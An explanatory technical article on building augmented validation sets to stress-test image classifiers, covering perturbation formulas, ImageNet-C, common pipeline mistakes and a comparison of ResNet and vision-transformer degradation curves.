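# Stress-testing image classifiers with augmented validation sets, and why one accuracy figure is not enough

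## What is an augmented validation set?

An augmented validation set is a copy of the labelled images that developers use to check an image classifier, with one property of every image changed by the same amount. To test how well a classifier works on dimly lit images, for instance, an engineer darkens every validation image equally, keeps the labels, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the darkened copies with its accuracy on the originals. A stress test repeats this with several amounts of change and several properties. The changes are like those that weather, cameras and file compression produce. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, someone computes a change to an image to fool one particular model.

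### Accuracy on held-out images

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It predicts the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which start with arbitrary numerical settings and learn useful ones by training on labelled images. The usual measure of success is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose labelled class is among the five highest-scoring. Clean accuracy means top-1 accuracy on unaltered validation images.

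A classifier could score well on its training images by memorising them. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for developers, therefore advises testing a model on different examples, and Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Developers usually split the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model while they work, and they use the test set for a final measurement. A tutorial from TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, uses 80% of a collection of flower photographs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

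The distinction between validation and test sets is blurred for ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most research on this subject. Its 2012 competition version has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The organisers withheld the test labels, and most researchers have reported accuracy on the validation set instead. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the two terms interchangeably.

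They also write out the assumption behind any such figure. Suppose that the labelled images a classifier will meet come from some distribution D, meaning a source that yields each kind of image with a certain probability. A developer would like to know the error rate over the whole of D:

L(D) = P( f(x) ≠ y ), for an image x with label y drawn at random from D

Here f(x) is the classifier's prediction. Nobody can compute L(D), because nobody has all the images, so the developer computes the error rate on a finite set S:

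L(S) = (number of images in S with f(x) ≠ y) / (number of images in S)

Accuracy is one minus the error. If the images in S are independent draws from D, and no one has tuned the model on them, accuracy on S differs from accuracy on D only by chance. For 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put this difference at no more than one percentage point in either direction, with 95% confidence. Tuning on S makes the estimate less reliable, because the model may then do better on those images than on D as a whole.

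*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result of a held-out test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. The contract does not cover data from other distributions. If a hospital replaces its scanner, or a company that tested its cameras by day starts to run them at night, the images come from a new distribution, and the old accuracy figure may no longer hold.

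### Random changes in training, fixed changes in testing

"Augmentation" usually refers to training. TensorFlow's tutorial describes it as a way to make a training set more diverse through random but realistic transformations. Software randomly rotates, flips or brightens each photograph, so the network learns from more varied images. The tutorial's code does this only to the training images, which is still the normal practice. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two networks on images of gastrointestinal disease, augmented its 3,200 training images but only resized and normalised its 400 validation and 400 test images, to keep the validation and test distributions unchanged.

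A stress test breaks the rule on purpose, and it needs a different kind of change. Two TensorFlow functions for brightness show the difference. *tf.image.adjust_brightness* takes an image and a number, delta, and adds delta to every pixel value. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a delta of 0.1 lifts a pixel from 0.30 to 0.40 and another from 0.75 to 0.85. *tf.image.random_brightness* takes an image and a limit, max_delta, picks a delta at random between −max_delta and +max_delta, and adds it to every pixel value. With a max_delta of 0.5, the value in the tutorial's training code, one photograph might come out darker by 0.42 and the next brighter by 0.07.

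Random brightness changes are useful in training, where the purpose is variety, but in validation they can hide a classifier's weaknesses. If one classifier is 70% accurate at every brightness, and another is 90% accurate on darkened images and 50% accurate on brightened ones, both score about 70% on a validation set with random brightness changes. Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of draws) makes the score repeatable, but the images still have a mixture of deltas. If the tester instead applies adjust_brightness with a delta of 0.2 to every image, the score measures accuracy at that delta alone.

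This reference uses its own term, *set delta*, for such a fixed, declared amount. Papers usually write "parameter value" or "severity level". Each kind of change, or perturbation, has its own unit. Rotation is set in degrees, while contrast is commonly set as a multiplier, where 1, not 0, means no change. For example, in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested medical image classifiers on images with a brightness factor of 1.5 and, separately, a contrast factor of 1.7, keeping each amount the same for all models. A severity level can be less precise than a set delta. On an example scale in *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), level 1 means any rotation of up to 10°.

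Write T(x, δ) for the image x after a perturbation with set delta δ. For a validation set of n images with labels, accuracy on the augmented set is

A(δ) = (number of images with f(T(x, δ)) = y) / n

Arif and colleagues define their robustness score by the same formula. A *sweep* is a series of augmented validation sets for one perturbation, running from no change to a large one. A *degradation curve* plots A(δ) against δ over the sweep. Nine brightness settings from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, including the unaltered set, would require 450,000 predictions on ImageNet's validation images. The reason to run a sweep is that conditions outside the laboratory vary in degree. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of snow, which ranges from a light fall to complete cover. One model may fail in any snow, while another may fail only when the snow hides most of the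 object.

The formula for A(δ) compares the prediction for an altered image with the label of the original, which is fair only if that label is still correct. The expectation that the prediction should stay the same is an example of what software engineers call a metamorphic relation, which specifies how a program's output should behave when its input changes in a certain way, even though the tester may not know the correct output in advance. The *label-preserving range* of a perturbation is the set of deltas for which the original label remains correct and a person could still give it. A brightness delta close to 1 is outside this range for almost any photograph, because it turns nearly every pixel white.

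### Accuracy, consistency and the worst case

"Robustness" has several meanings in this literature. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C set of corrupted images, separate three quantities. One is average accuracy under a change:

average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

The letter c stands for a corruption, such as a certain amount of blur, and the average gives each corruption a weight that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. Another is prediction consistency:

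average over ε of P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) )

Here ε is a small perturbation, and the label y has dropped out of the formula. A classifier that takes a car for a lorry before and after the change is perfectly consistent on that image. It also follows that a tester can measure consistency on images that nobody has labelled. The remaining quantity is worst-case accuracy over a small budget:

minimum over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

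Unlike a brightness delta, this δ is a pattern of numbers, one for each pixel value, that an adversary tailors to the classifier. ‖δ‖ is the size of the pattern, measured for instance by the largest change to any single pixel, and b is the maximum size allowed. In many experiments the adversary can choose a different δ for each image, so an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change.

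The three can come apart even in a very small case. The table gives invented predictions for five images at three angles of rotation.

| Label | Prediction at 0° | Prediction at 10° | Prediction at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | dog |
| dog | dog | cat | dog |
| car | lorry | bus | bus |
| lorry | car | lorry | lorry |
| bird | bird | bird | bird |

Accuracy is 60% at every angle, so the degradation curve is flat. Consistency with the unrotated images is only 40% at both 10° and 20°. If an adversary could choose among the three angles for each image, the classifier would get only the bird right, an accuracy of 20%.

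A change in accuracy limits how high consistency can be. Let l be the share of images whose predictions go from right to wrong, g the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong class to another. Accuracy changes from A(0) to A(0) − l + g, while consistency is 1 − l − g − w. If accuracy falls by ten points, at least 10% of the predictions have changed. If accuracy stays the same, l equals g, but many predictions may still have changed. This is a good reason to report the two separately, as *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) does. Its baseline network, trained without shifted images, gave two randomly shifted copies of the same small photograph the same class only 88.1% of the time.

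The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be very large on real data. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ImageNet images by up to 30° either way and tested a ResNet-50, a standard network. It classified 75.96% of the unrotated images correctly, and 67.90% when each image was rotated by a random angle. When the researchers tried 31 evenly spaced angles on every image and counted the image as wrong if any of them fooled the network, accuracy fell to 44.98%. In a sweep that applied each of those 31 angles to all the images in turn, the lowest accuracy would be between 44.98% and roughly 67.90%. It could not be below 44.98%, because any image misclassified during the sweep is already counted as wrong in that figure, and it could not exceed the mean of the 31 accuracies, which the random-angle figure approximates.

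An augmented validation set measures average accuracy one change at a time, with A(δ) estimating the probability inside that average. The mean over a whole sweep equals the full average only if the weights match how often each amount occurs in use, and there is no reason to expect equal weights to do so. Measuring consistency takes little extra work if the tester has saved the prediction for every image and not just the total. The set cannot measure worst-case accuracy. Counting the images that the classifier gets right at every δ in the sweep gives only an upper limit, because some amount between two tested ones may still cause an error, and an adversary who can alter individual pixels has far more options than any sweep covers.

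### Where augmented sets belong among stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to compare retrained copies of the same model. They define a stress test as an evaluation that probes a model with specially designed inputs to check an explicit expectation about its behaviour, and they describe three types. A stratified evaluation divides an existing test set into subgroups, for example by patients' skin type, and compares performance between them without altering any image. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. A contrastive evaluation examines how the output varies within matched sets, each made up of one original and its altered versions.

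A tester makes an augmented validation set by applying a transformation T to every validation image and keeping its label, which turns each pair (x, y) into (T(x), y). Another way to obtain shifted data is to collect new photographs by a different procedure or with a different instrument. The resulting difference between the two sets of real photographs is a natural shift, and no one chose its size or knows everything it involves.

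The same augmented images can also be used for the other types of test. Pairing each image with its original makes the test contrastive, which is how one computes consistency. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this comparison because an aggregate score can hide finer patterns. Splitting the augmented set by subgroup makes the test stratified too. For example, a clinic could check whether darkening reduces accuracy more on photographs of dark skin than of light skin.

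Stammel and colleagues call tests with fixed changes of brightness, contrast or blur "classical". They contrast these with a newer way of making shifted data, in which a generative model redraws a chest X-ray as though a different make of scanner had taken it. The model has to learn from examples what a change of scanner looks like, and it may also alter other things in the image. A fixed change is cruder, but anyone can state exactly what it did to the image and repeat it.

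## How is an augmented validation set built, step by step?

The tester chooses one property, such as brightness, and lists fixed amounts to change it by, including one that leaves the image unchanged. Software applies each change to every validation image, keeps the original labels, runs the classifier on the results and stores every prediction. How large the changes should be depends on how far the property can shift before the label becomes wrong, and on the conditions the classifier will meet in use.

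In pseudocode, a sweep looks like this:

```
model.freeze()
for delta in deltas:                      # includes the "no change" value
    correct = 0
    for id, image, label in validation_set:
        x = resize_and_crop(image)        # pixel values from 0 to 1
        x = T(x, delta, seed_from(id))    # the perturbation
        x = clip(x, 0, 1)
        prediction = model(normalise(x))
        save(id, delta, label, prediction)
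        if prediction == label: correct = correct + 1
    accuracy[delta] = correct / n
```

Freezing the model means that nothing in it may adapt to the altered images. Many networks can still adapt with fixed weights because they contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In evaluation mode these layers use averages from training, but in training mode they use the averages of the current batch. If every image in that batch is equally dark, the rescaling cancels part of the darkening, and the network scores better than it would in use. A tester can detect layers left in training mode by changing the batch size, which should not affect accuracy.

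Saving each prediction with the image's identifier lets the tester compute consistency and compare two models image by image. TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C, for example, stores a file name with every image and label.

Keeping the labels is simple in image classification because a class name applies to the whole image. In object detection, a label also gives the position of a box around each object, so the boxes have to move with the pixels. The detection data tool described in NVIDIA's *Offline Data Augmentation* therefore applies rotations and shifts to both images and labels, but colour changes to images only.

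### Formulas for seven perturbations

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Let x be one of these values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | New value | No change at |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x + δ | δ = 0 |
| Contrast | m + δ(x − m), where m is the mean of that colour channel in the image | δ = 1 |
| Hue | convert the pixel to HSV, replace H with H + δ, convert back | δ = 0 |
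| Gaussian noise | x + δz, where z is a new random draw for every value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | δ = 0 |

HSV describes a colour by its hue (position on a colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). Hue is circular, so if adding to it gives a number above 1, it wraps around (1.2 becomes 0.2).

Geometric perturbations move pixels and leave their colours alone. For a pixel in column u and row v of an image with its centre at (a, b), the new position (u′, v′) is:

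Rotation by an angle δ: u′ = a + (u − a) cos δ − (v − b) sin δ and v′ = b + (u − a) sin δ + (v − b) cos δ

Translation by δ pixels to the right: u′ = u + δ and v′ = v

Scaling by a factor δ: u′ = a + δ(u − a) and v′ = b + δ(v − b)

Software libraries use the same names for slightly different operations, especially for brightness. TensorFlow's brightness function with a delta of 0.2 turns a dull red pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) into (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), a paler red. ImageNet-C adds the same delta to the V of HSV, which preserves the ratios between the colours and gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every value by 1 + B/10, where B is the brightness level. At B = 2 the pixel becomes (0.72, 0.36, 0.36), and a black pixel stays black at every level. A full description of a test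 therefore includes the formula as well as a setting such as "brightness +0.2".

The setting that leaves an image unchanged also differs between tools. TensorFlow scales contrast around each channel's mean, as in the table. According to R Documentation's *Adjust the contrast of an image*, a factor of 1 returns the original and a factor of 0 gives solid grey. In NVIDIA's tool, which scales contrast around a fixed centre (commonly 127.5 on a scale of 0 to 255), 0 leaves the image unchanged. For hue, TensorFlow's *tf.image.adjust_hue* takes a delta between −1 and 1. The *adjust_hue* function in PyTorch, another widely used machine learning library, accepts −0.5 to 0.5, and either extreme gives the complementary colour. A shift of 0.1 in either library equals 36° in NVIDIA's tool, which measures hue in degrees.

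Tools differ in the sign and unit they use for angles. Image software usually counts rows downwards, so the rotation formula above turns the picture clockwise when δ is positive, whereas PyTorch's *rotate* turns it counter-clockwise. NVIDIA's tool accepts degrees or radians, and someone who means 10° but enters 10 radians will rotate every image by about 213°.

### Clipping

An image file cannot hold a value brighter than white. After most colour changes, software therefore has to clip the result, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. Here is a brightness delta of 0.2 applied to four pixel values:

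| Original | After adding 0.2 | After clipping | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The stated δ is 0.2, but the average change is only 0.125. A positive δ changes a pixel of value x by the smaller of δ and 1 − x, so a photograph of a polar bear on snow changes much less than one of a black cat. The last two pixels have also become identical. If the difference between them was the texture of the bear's fur, that texture is lost, so a drop in accuracy at this δ may be due to lost detail as much as to brightness itself. Darkening has the same effects on shadows.

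Clipping also affects noise. At a standard deviation of 0.38, the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, about 19% of draws push even a mid-grey value of 0.5 out of range. To measure how much the images actually changed, a tester can compute the mean absolute difference between altered and original pixels at each level and report it next to the delta.

Some functions leave clipping to the user. In the example for TensorFlow's *adjust_brightness*, the function raises a floating-point value of 12.0 to 12.1 without applying an upper limit. The TensorFlow tutorial on augmentation clips values to the range 0 to 1 in a separate step. Without that step, the network receives values brighter than white, which no ordinary photograph contains. Printing the minimum and maximum values of a few altered images is enough to catch this.

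### How Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the best-known collection of augmented validation sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies of the set and 3.75 million images. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
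- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each severity level stands for one or more constants in the code. YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of that code, has these settings for images wider than 64 pixels:

| Corruption | What the number sets | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
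|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Brightness | amount added to V | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | factor | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Saturate | factor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only brightens images, so it doesn't show how a classifier performs at dusk. The contrast corruption only reduces contrast. The first two saturation levels reduce colour, while the other three intensify it. Snow has seven constants per level, and several of them change at once. Severity levels like these are a convenient ranking of difficulty, but a curve plotted against them has no physical unit on its horizontal axis.

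The constants also depend on image size. For images of 32 pixels or less, YAMLE's standard deviations for Gaussian noise run from 0.04 to 0.10, so level 5 on a small image has less noise than level 2 on a large one. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early draft of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) found that scores on corrupted 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

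At a fixed severity, Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the pattern from image to image where they could. For example, every image has its own fog cloud. This fits a set delta as long as the amount stays fixed and only the arrangement is random.

They made four further corruptions for use during development, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. A researcher who tuned a network on the 15 main corruptions would overestimate its robustness to new ones, so the extra four serve as a validation set for robustness. Under the protocol, researchers should avoid training on the main corruptions and say so clearly if they do. Researchers still use the recipe. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, tests them on two of the corruptions, Gaussian noise and shot noise, because only these lowered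 accuracy consistently across networks. It leaves out level 5, which changes the images too drastically.

### Choices that silently alter the result

Two testers can follow the same procedure with the same deltas and still get different curves if their code around the perturbation differs. Any of the mistakes below can occur without producing an error message.

Before an image reaches a network, software normally resizes it, crops it to a square and normalises the pixel values. Resizing an image after perturbing it can change the perturbation's strength. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to a 448 × 448 image, and software then shrinks it to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of four pixels. Averaging four independent draws halves the standard deviation, so the network receives noise of about 0.09. That is close to ImageNet-C's level 1, although the tester recorded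 0.18, the figure for level 3. The same resizing also halves a blur or translation measured in pixels.

The order of cropping and altering an image matters mostly for geometric changes. A common ImageNet recipe resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. If the tester shifts the image before cropping, a shift of up to 16 pixels brings in real scenery from the margin. The same shift after cropping brings in blank border.

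Normalisation typically subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Adding 0.2 after this step is therefore equivalent to adding only 0.045 before it. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 after normalisation is worse, because every value below the mean is now negative and becomes the same mid-tone. According to PyTorch's documentation, its hue function does not work on images with negative values, whether these come from normalisation or interpolation.

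There is no single correct order for these steps. A camera's noise arises before resizing, but validation photographs come in many sizes, so a fixed number of pixels means a different relative change in each. The order in the pseudocode treats every image the same way and is a sensible default, provided that the tester states it. Errors are easy to make here, and the release notes for TensorFlow's edition of ImageNet-C list a fix to the order of cropping and resizing. The best way to detect such errors is to capture the numbers that enter the network, undo the normalisation, and compare the altered and unaltered versions. If the brightness delta is 0.2, mid-grey pixels should differ by 0.2 between the two.

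**Pixel scale.** Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many programs convert these to fractions from 0 to 1. TensorFlow's *adjust_brightness* rescales whole-number images automatically but uses floating-point values as they are. If someone has converted the image to floating point without dividing by 255, a delta of 0.2 changes each value by less than a thousandth of the full range. The degradation curve is then flat, and the classifier appears unaffected by brightness. The opposite mistake is possible with Posit's *layer_random_brightness*, which assumes a scale of 0 to 255 by default. On an image already scaled to 0 to 1, a factor of 0.2 would add 51 to every value, and accuracy would collapse at the smallest change. A curve that stays flat across a wide sweep, or drops sharply at the first step, is a reason to print the pixel range.

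**Interpolation.** After a rotation, most pixels of the new image correspond to points between pixels of the old one, so software must estimate their colours. Suppose a point lies three tenths of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to a neighbour with value 0.8. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closer pixel and gives 0.2. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average and gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Copying leaves jagged edges and averaging leaves a slight blur, so a rotation test always partly measures how the classifier handles one of these effects.

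PyTorch's *rotate* copies the nearest pixel by default. Other libraries have other defaults and can use the same word for a different setting. In a forum thread called *How to replace scipy.ndimage.rotate with torchvision*, a user rotated the same small grid by 60° in SciPy and PyTorch with both set to "nearest", and got different numbers. The setting controls what happens beyond the edge of the image in SciPy's function, but interpolation in PyTorch's. To find out how much the interpolation method matters, a tester can rotate the images by the same angle with two methods and compare the accuracies.

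Rotating a square image inside a frame of the same size leaves four empty triangles at the corners. They cover 7% of the frame at 10° and 15% at 30°. PyTorch's *RandomRotation* fills them with 0 (black) by default, so a drop in accuracy could come from the rotation, the triangles, or both. Painting the same triangles onto the upright images and measuring accuracy again tests the effect of the triangles alone. If accuracy falls, the triangles are responsible for some of the drop on the rotated images.

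With the 256-to-224 recipe, rotating the image by up to about 9° before the crop leaves no blank corners. For larger angles, a contributor to another PyTorch forum thread, *Torchvision.transforms.functional.rotate( fill with nearest pixels*, suggests extending the image outwards by repeating its edge pixels, rotating it, and cropping back to the original frame. The elastic corruption in YAMLE's copy of the ImageNet-C code mirrors the image at its borders instead. Both methods add content that wasn't in the original image, but its colours are plausible. Translation and shrinking leave blank strips, which require the same decision about how to fill them.

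**Saving as JPEG.** JPEG files are small because the format discards fine detail that people barely notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. This damage can greatly reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested an Inception-v3 network, trained on noisy images, at the highest level of Gaussian noise. The network scored 57% when software added the noise in memory and 10% on the released files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

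Saving the noisy images as JPEGs can change the conclusion of a comparison as well as the score. Across the five levels of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network averaged 67.5% accuracy and an ordinary one 40.3% when the images were kept in memory. On the JPEG files, the gap was much smaller, at 40.3% to 36.6%. The noise-trained network had probably learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression removes that independence.

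*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats "in memory" and "on disk" versions of most corruptions as separate tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the released files, according to the readme reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, because they make evaluation deterministic and the same for everyone. That is a good reason to save files, but not to save them as JPEGs. A lossless format such as PNG is equally repeatable and keeps the exact pixel values. It needs far more space, since the raw pixels of ImageNet-C at 224 × 224 come to more than 500 gigabytes, but a tester with a few thousand validation images can easily store them. If the classifier will receive JPEGs in use, the test should include compression, and the unaltered set should be compressed too.

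**Random seed.** Noise with a fixed standard deviation is still random, so code that sets no seed produces a different validation set on every run. Models evaluated in separate runs are then tested on different images. TensorFlow fixes the randomness in its version of ImageNet-C, so anyone who regenerates the set gets the same images. Building the set twice and comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) shows whether the seed works.

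The opposite error is to reset the seed to the same number before each image. Every image of the same size then gets the same noise pattern, and the score depends on the quirks of that pattern. Subtracting the originals from two altered images of the same size reveals the error, because the differences match wherever pixel values were not clipped. Deriving the seed from the image's identifier, as the pseudocode does, avoids both problems and gives each image the same noise even if the processing order changes. Python's built-in hash function is unsuitable for deriving the seed because, by default, it gives a different number for the same text in each session.

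Using the same random pattern at every level of the sweep also makes the degradation curve smoother, because only the pattern's strength changes between points.

### Checks before trusting the numbers

The most useful check is to run the sweep's code at the setting for no change. The result must match clean accuracy exactly, and each image should get the same class as before, which the tester can check against the saved predictions. Even a small discrepancy means something else differs between the two runs, such as the crop, the order of the labels, or a few images that failed to load. The no-change setting depends on the function and is not always 0. Converting to HSV and back can leave tiny rounding differences even at this setting, but these should change hardly any predictions.

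This check can't detect a mistake in pixel scale, because adding zero has no effect on any scale. Testing the other end of the range, a brightness delta of 1, can reveal the mistake. That delta should turn every image completely white, so a frozen classifier must give them all the same class. On ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, accuracy must then be exactly 0.1%.

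As a separate control for damage from resampling and compression, the tester should run unchanged images through the entire pipeline, including saving and reloading. If clean accuracy is 76.0% and the reloaded images score 75.2%, the pipeline lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and the tester should measure degradation from the lower figure. To test interpolation, the tester can rotate the images by 10° and back, since a 0° rotation lands every pixel exactly on another and so doesn't interpolate. Rotating there and back resamples the images twice, so it gives a rough upper estimate of the harm.

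Even this control can miss an interaction between compression and the augmentation. ImageNet's photographs were already JPEGs, so another light compression would probably do little to the clean ones, yet the noise-trained Inception-v3 lost 47 points when compression followed strong noise. So it is worth also comparing saved and unsaved images at the largest delta, using a few hundred if the full set is too slow.

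Finally, a person should look at samples from every level, preferably the same 20 or so images each time, as they enter the network. Plotting software can hide faults by clipping values for display, so the minimum and maximum should appear beside each picture. The log of the TensorFlow tutorial contains repeated warnings about such clipping, because values of up to 255 went to a plotting function that expected floating-point images to range from 0 to 1.

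Published sets need inspection too. In August 2023, four years after the original paper, a user uploaded *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)* (2023), a version of the 64 × 64 edition with repaired frost images. Anyone comparing frost scores on that edition has to know which files each researcher used. Checksums identify the files, and *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)* lists one for each of its two files.

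## What does a sweep show that clean accuracy hides?

A sweep shows how quickly a classifier's accuracy falls as one property of the images changes, and where it starts to fall steeply. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can differ widely in both, and a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean images can be less accurate on altered ones. The saved predictions also show whether a change turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, in which case accuracy may hardly change even though many predictions do.

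### A sweep over four networks

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) reports the result for every setting in a sweep of four networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, with 50 and 152 layers, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learn how the patches relate to each other. Maheshwari rotated, shifted and scaled all 50,000 validation images, added Gaussian noise to them, and covered part of each with a rectangle (a cutout). The two ResNets' clean accuracies, measured on the unaltered images, matched PyTorch's published figures to within a hundredth of a point.

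The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for some of the settings.

| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Rotation by 10° | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| Rotation by 25° | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| Rotation by 45° | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Rotation by 90° | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
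| Noise level 0.2 | 52.9 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| Noise level 0.3 | 35.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 58.9 |
| Noise level 0.4 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
| Cutout, half the height and width | 66.4 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Shift right by 25% of the width | 71.2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Shift right by 50% of the width | 46.8 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 50.7 |
| Scaling to 0.5 | 59.5 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Scaling to 1.5 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.7 |

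On clean images, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are less than half a point apart, so clean accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. ViT-B/16 leads by almost 18 points at noise level 0.3 but trails by 3 points under a 90° rotation. In the rotation sweep, ViT-B/16 is slightly ahead at 0° and 5°, level at 10°, and behind at every larger angle. Blank corners from rotation cannot explain the low scores at 90°, because a square image turned by 90° has none.

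Choosing between ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 is harder. ResNet-152 is 1.7 points better on clean images and still narrowly ahead at noise level 0.1, but it is behind at 0.2 and trails by 9 points at 0.4. Yet it beats ViT-B/16 at every rotation in the table and at both scales. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the type of change. If the images will come from a cheap sensor in poor light, ViT-B/16 may be the better choice despite its lower clean accuracy.

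The ResNets and the transformers came from different code repositories and may have been trained differently, and even retraining one network from a new random start can shift its results. The table therefore does not show that the transformer architecture itself makes a model resistant to noise.

Each of Maheshwari's noise levels is most likely a fixed standard deviation on a scale of 0 to 1, which makes it a set delta, although the paper describes the levels in two other ways. The text describes a standard deviation "varying between 0 and" each level, while the tables call the level a variance, multiplied by 255. The level is very unlikely to be a variance, because a variance of 0.3 × 255 means a standard deviation of about 9 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is less than half that of the mildest noise in ImageNet-C, and noise that weak would not halve a network's accuracy. The software also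 cannot have drawn each image's standard deviation evenly between 0 and the level. If it had, three quarters of the images at level 0.4 would have noise below 0.3, and ResNet-50 would get 35.6% of those right, as it does at level 0.3. Its accuracy at level 0.4 would then be at least 0.75 × 35.6 = 26.7%, but the table has 21.9%.

### How to read a degradation curve

The slope near the no-change point deserves the most attention because small changes are usually the most common in use. Rotating images by 5° lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 0.12 points per degree, compared with 0.43 points per degree between 25° and 45°. Even a noise level of 0.05 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.9 points and ViT-L/16's by 0.7. Slopes can be compared between networks but not between perturbations, because rotation and noise are measured in different units.

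Maheshwari uses such early losses to question the value of small gains in clean accuracy. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers, raises clean accuracy by 2.2 points. Tilting the camera by 10° lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.6 points.

Some curves stay almost flat and then drop. Shifting the image by 10% of its width lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.7 points, but going from 35% to 50% lowers it by another 18. Shrinking the image produces a steeper drop. At scales of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, ResNet-50 scores 59.5%, 45.7%, 25.1% and 4.7%. A steep drop between two neighbouring deltas is a reason to test values in between. It can also mean that the image no longer contains the information needed for the label, since a 224-pixel-wide image is only 45 pixels wide at a scale of 0.2.

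Curves usually flatten again at the bottom because little accuracy remains, though a reader could mistake this for resistance. ResNet-50 loses 17 points between noise levels 0.2 and 0.3 but only 11 between 0.5 and 1, because its accuracy at 0.5 is already down to 12.9%.

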